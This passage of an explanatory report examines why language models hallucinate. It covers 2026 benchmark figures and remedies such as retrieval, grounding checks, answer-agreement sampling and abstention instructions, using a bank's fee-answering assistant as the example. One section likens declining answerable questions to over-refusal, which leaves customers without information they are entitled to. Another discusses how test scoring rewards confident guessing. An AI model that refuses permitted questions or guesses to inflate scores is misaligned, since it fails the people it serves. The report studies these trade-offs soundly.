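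In *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about OpenAI's announcement, Abbott objects that the account confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. Pretraining does reward a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is correct. The theorem avoids this issue by assuming that all the training text is true. Real text contains errors, which should lead models to make more errors, so the objection doesn't undermine the theorem's lower limit on errors, though it does mean the theorem leaves out part of the problem.

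*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, defines a "fact" as anything in the documents the model learns from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, and last year's overdraft fee is still a fact if the old price list is among the training documents. The 2025 version defines errors separately but still assumes that the training text contains none, so it doesn't deal with facts that change either.

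The argument about tests proves that guessing raises a model's score on most of them, but it doesn't measure how many false answers result from developers pursuing those scores. Developers evidently consider more than test scores, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is an independent test of what models can recall about business, law, health, science and other fields without searching the web. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and declined questions.

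At the beginning of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on this test, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore high despite its knowledge, at about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have been right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

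A model can also have a very low rate because it answers very few questions. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on an older version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model so small that it probably declined most of the questions.

Developers' own figures usually come from different tasks. According to AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checked the answers. It's unclear whether GPT-5.2 could also search the web.

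The gap between 0.8% and 5.8% isn't surprising, because most responses make several claims. If a response makes seven claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 5.5%. The bank should ask whether a supplier is quoting the error rate per claim or per response.

In May 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, as Signal and Syntax's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) reported. That is a large improvement if it holds up outside the company's tests, but a deployer can't work out from a relative figure how many false claims remain.

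OpenAI's percentages can't be compared with those of Artificial Analysis to rank models, because the two tests use different questions and calculate their percentages from different totals. Neither test covered the bank's fees, so the bank has to check a sample of its assistant's answers.

### Looking the answer up

The most obvious remedy is retrieval, which the Protein Data Bank's assistant also uses. The model answers from a passage that the software finds in the price list, rather than from memory. This should prevent most wrong answers about fees, but the search can return last year's list or the page for business accounts. If it finds nothing, the model may guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when a search fails.

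The bank can then run a grounding check, in which a second model breaks the finished answer into claims and scores how well the passage supports each one. If the passage gives the fee as £20 and the answer gives £12, the score should be low, and the software can withhold the answer or have the first model try again.

A check that compares answers with a source passage has a threshold and raises false alarms, like a classifier. It might block "£240 a year" because the passage only mentions £20 a month. False answers, like forbidden messages, are a small minority, so most of what even a fairly accurate check blocks may be correct.

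It also misses errors that come from the passage. An answer taken faithfully from an outdated price list gets a perfect score. A reply of "£20 a month" to a student might also get one if the passage lists that fee for one account and no fee for student accounts. The bank's software should take the amount straight from the fee database wherever it can, and leave only the surrounding sentence to the model. Somebody still has to keep the database up to date, and the software has to pick the right account.

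### Comparing several answers

When there is no document to check, the software can ask the model the same question more than once. The reason, described in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, is that a model that lacks the knowledge may give incompatible answers each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version in their 2026 study. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The software used the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The table gives the results for questions that included no scoring rule. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

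| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

All four models gave far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's right answers fell by 10 percentage points and its wrong answers by 19. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. On a test that counts only right answers, the model appears to have got worse.

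The method takes three model calls instead of one, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model gives the same wrong fee 80% of the time, two answers will agree on that fee 64% of the time. This may be why 20% of Opus 4.5's answers were still wrong. Retrieval can make this worse, because two answers based on the same outdated page will almost certainly agree.

### Training and instructing a model to abstain

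A developer can also train the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge, and OpenAI's results for GPT-5-thinking-mini suggest that OpenAI did this. A deployer that rents a model can't train it this way, but can add an instruction or a separate check that makes the assistant decline when it lacks evidence.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such an instruction, alone and combined with a separate check, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. With both, the models answered when they should have abstained on 0% to 4% of 50 test items. The instruction alone brought GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to 0%, so the check had no measurable benefit for them. Both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

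All three models are old, and the test had only 50 items. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, a score of 0% on a test that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo still had trouble with items in which the evidence conflicted. The bank would have the same problem if its website and its price list gave different fees.

Declining an answerable question is much like over-refusal. A customer who asks about her overdraft fee doesn't learn it in either case, though "I can't find that fee, but your branch can tell you" is more useful than a refusal. Plain abstention also withholds partial knowledge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme of right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess £20".

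These checks are easier to evaluate than defences against jailbreaks because the customer asking about her overdraft wants a true answer. Average-case reliability is therefore the right measure, and it should hold as long as the products, documents and model stay the same.

### Correcting one answer at a time

After the customer complains, the bank can fix the overdraft answer within minutes by correcting the price list or adding an approved reply. An Air Canada employee told Moffatt in February 2023 that the airline had noted the problem so it could update its chatbot. A correction like this can be completely reliable for that one question.

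Giving the model the correct overdraft fee does not help it get the price of a replacement card right, because each fee is a separate fact that the bank has to supply. A patch built from one jailbreak, by contrast, can stop related attacks because they have something in common.

Training the model on the missing facts isn't dependable either. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new information first reduced hallucination, then increased it. The bank would also have to repeat the training whenever a fee changed.

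The causes also need different fixes. If the model doesn't have the fee, it needs a document that states it. If it miscounts letters, the fix is a better model or a calculator. If it guesses confidently, it needs training that rewards saying "I don't know". An approved reply can also go out of date. If the bank raises the fee to £22 in January and nobody updates the reply, the text meant to correct the model will give customers the wrong fee.
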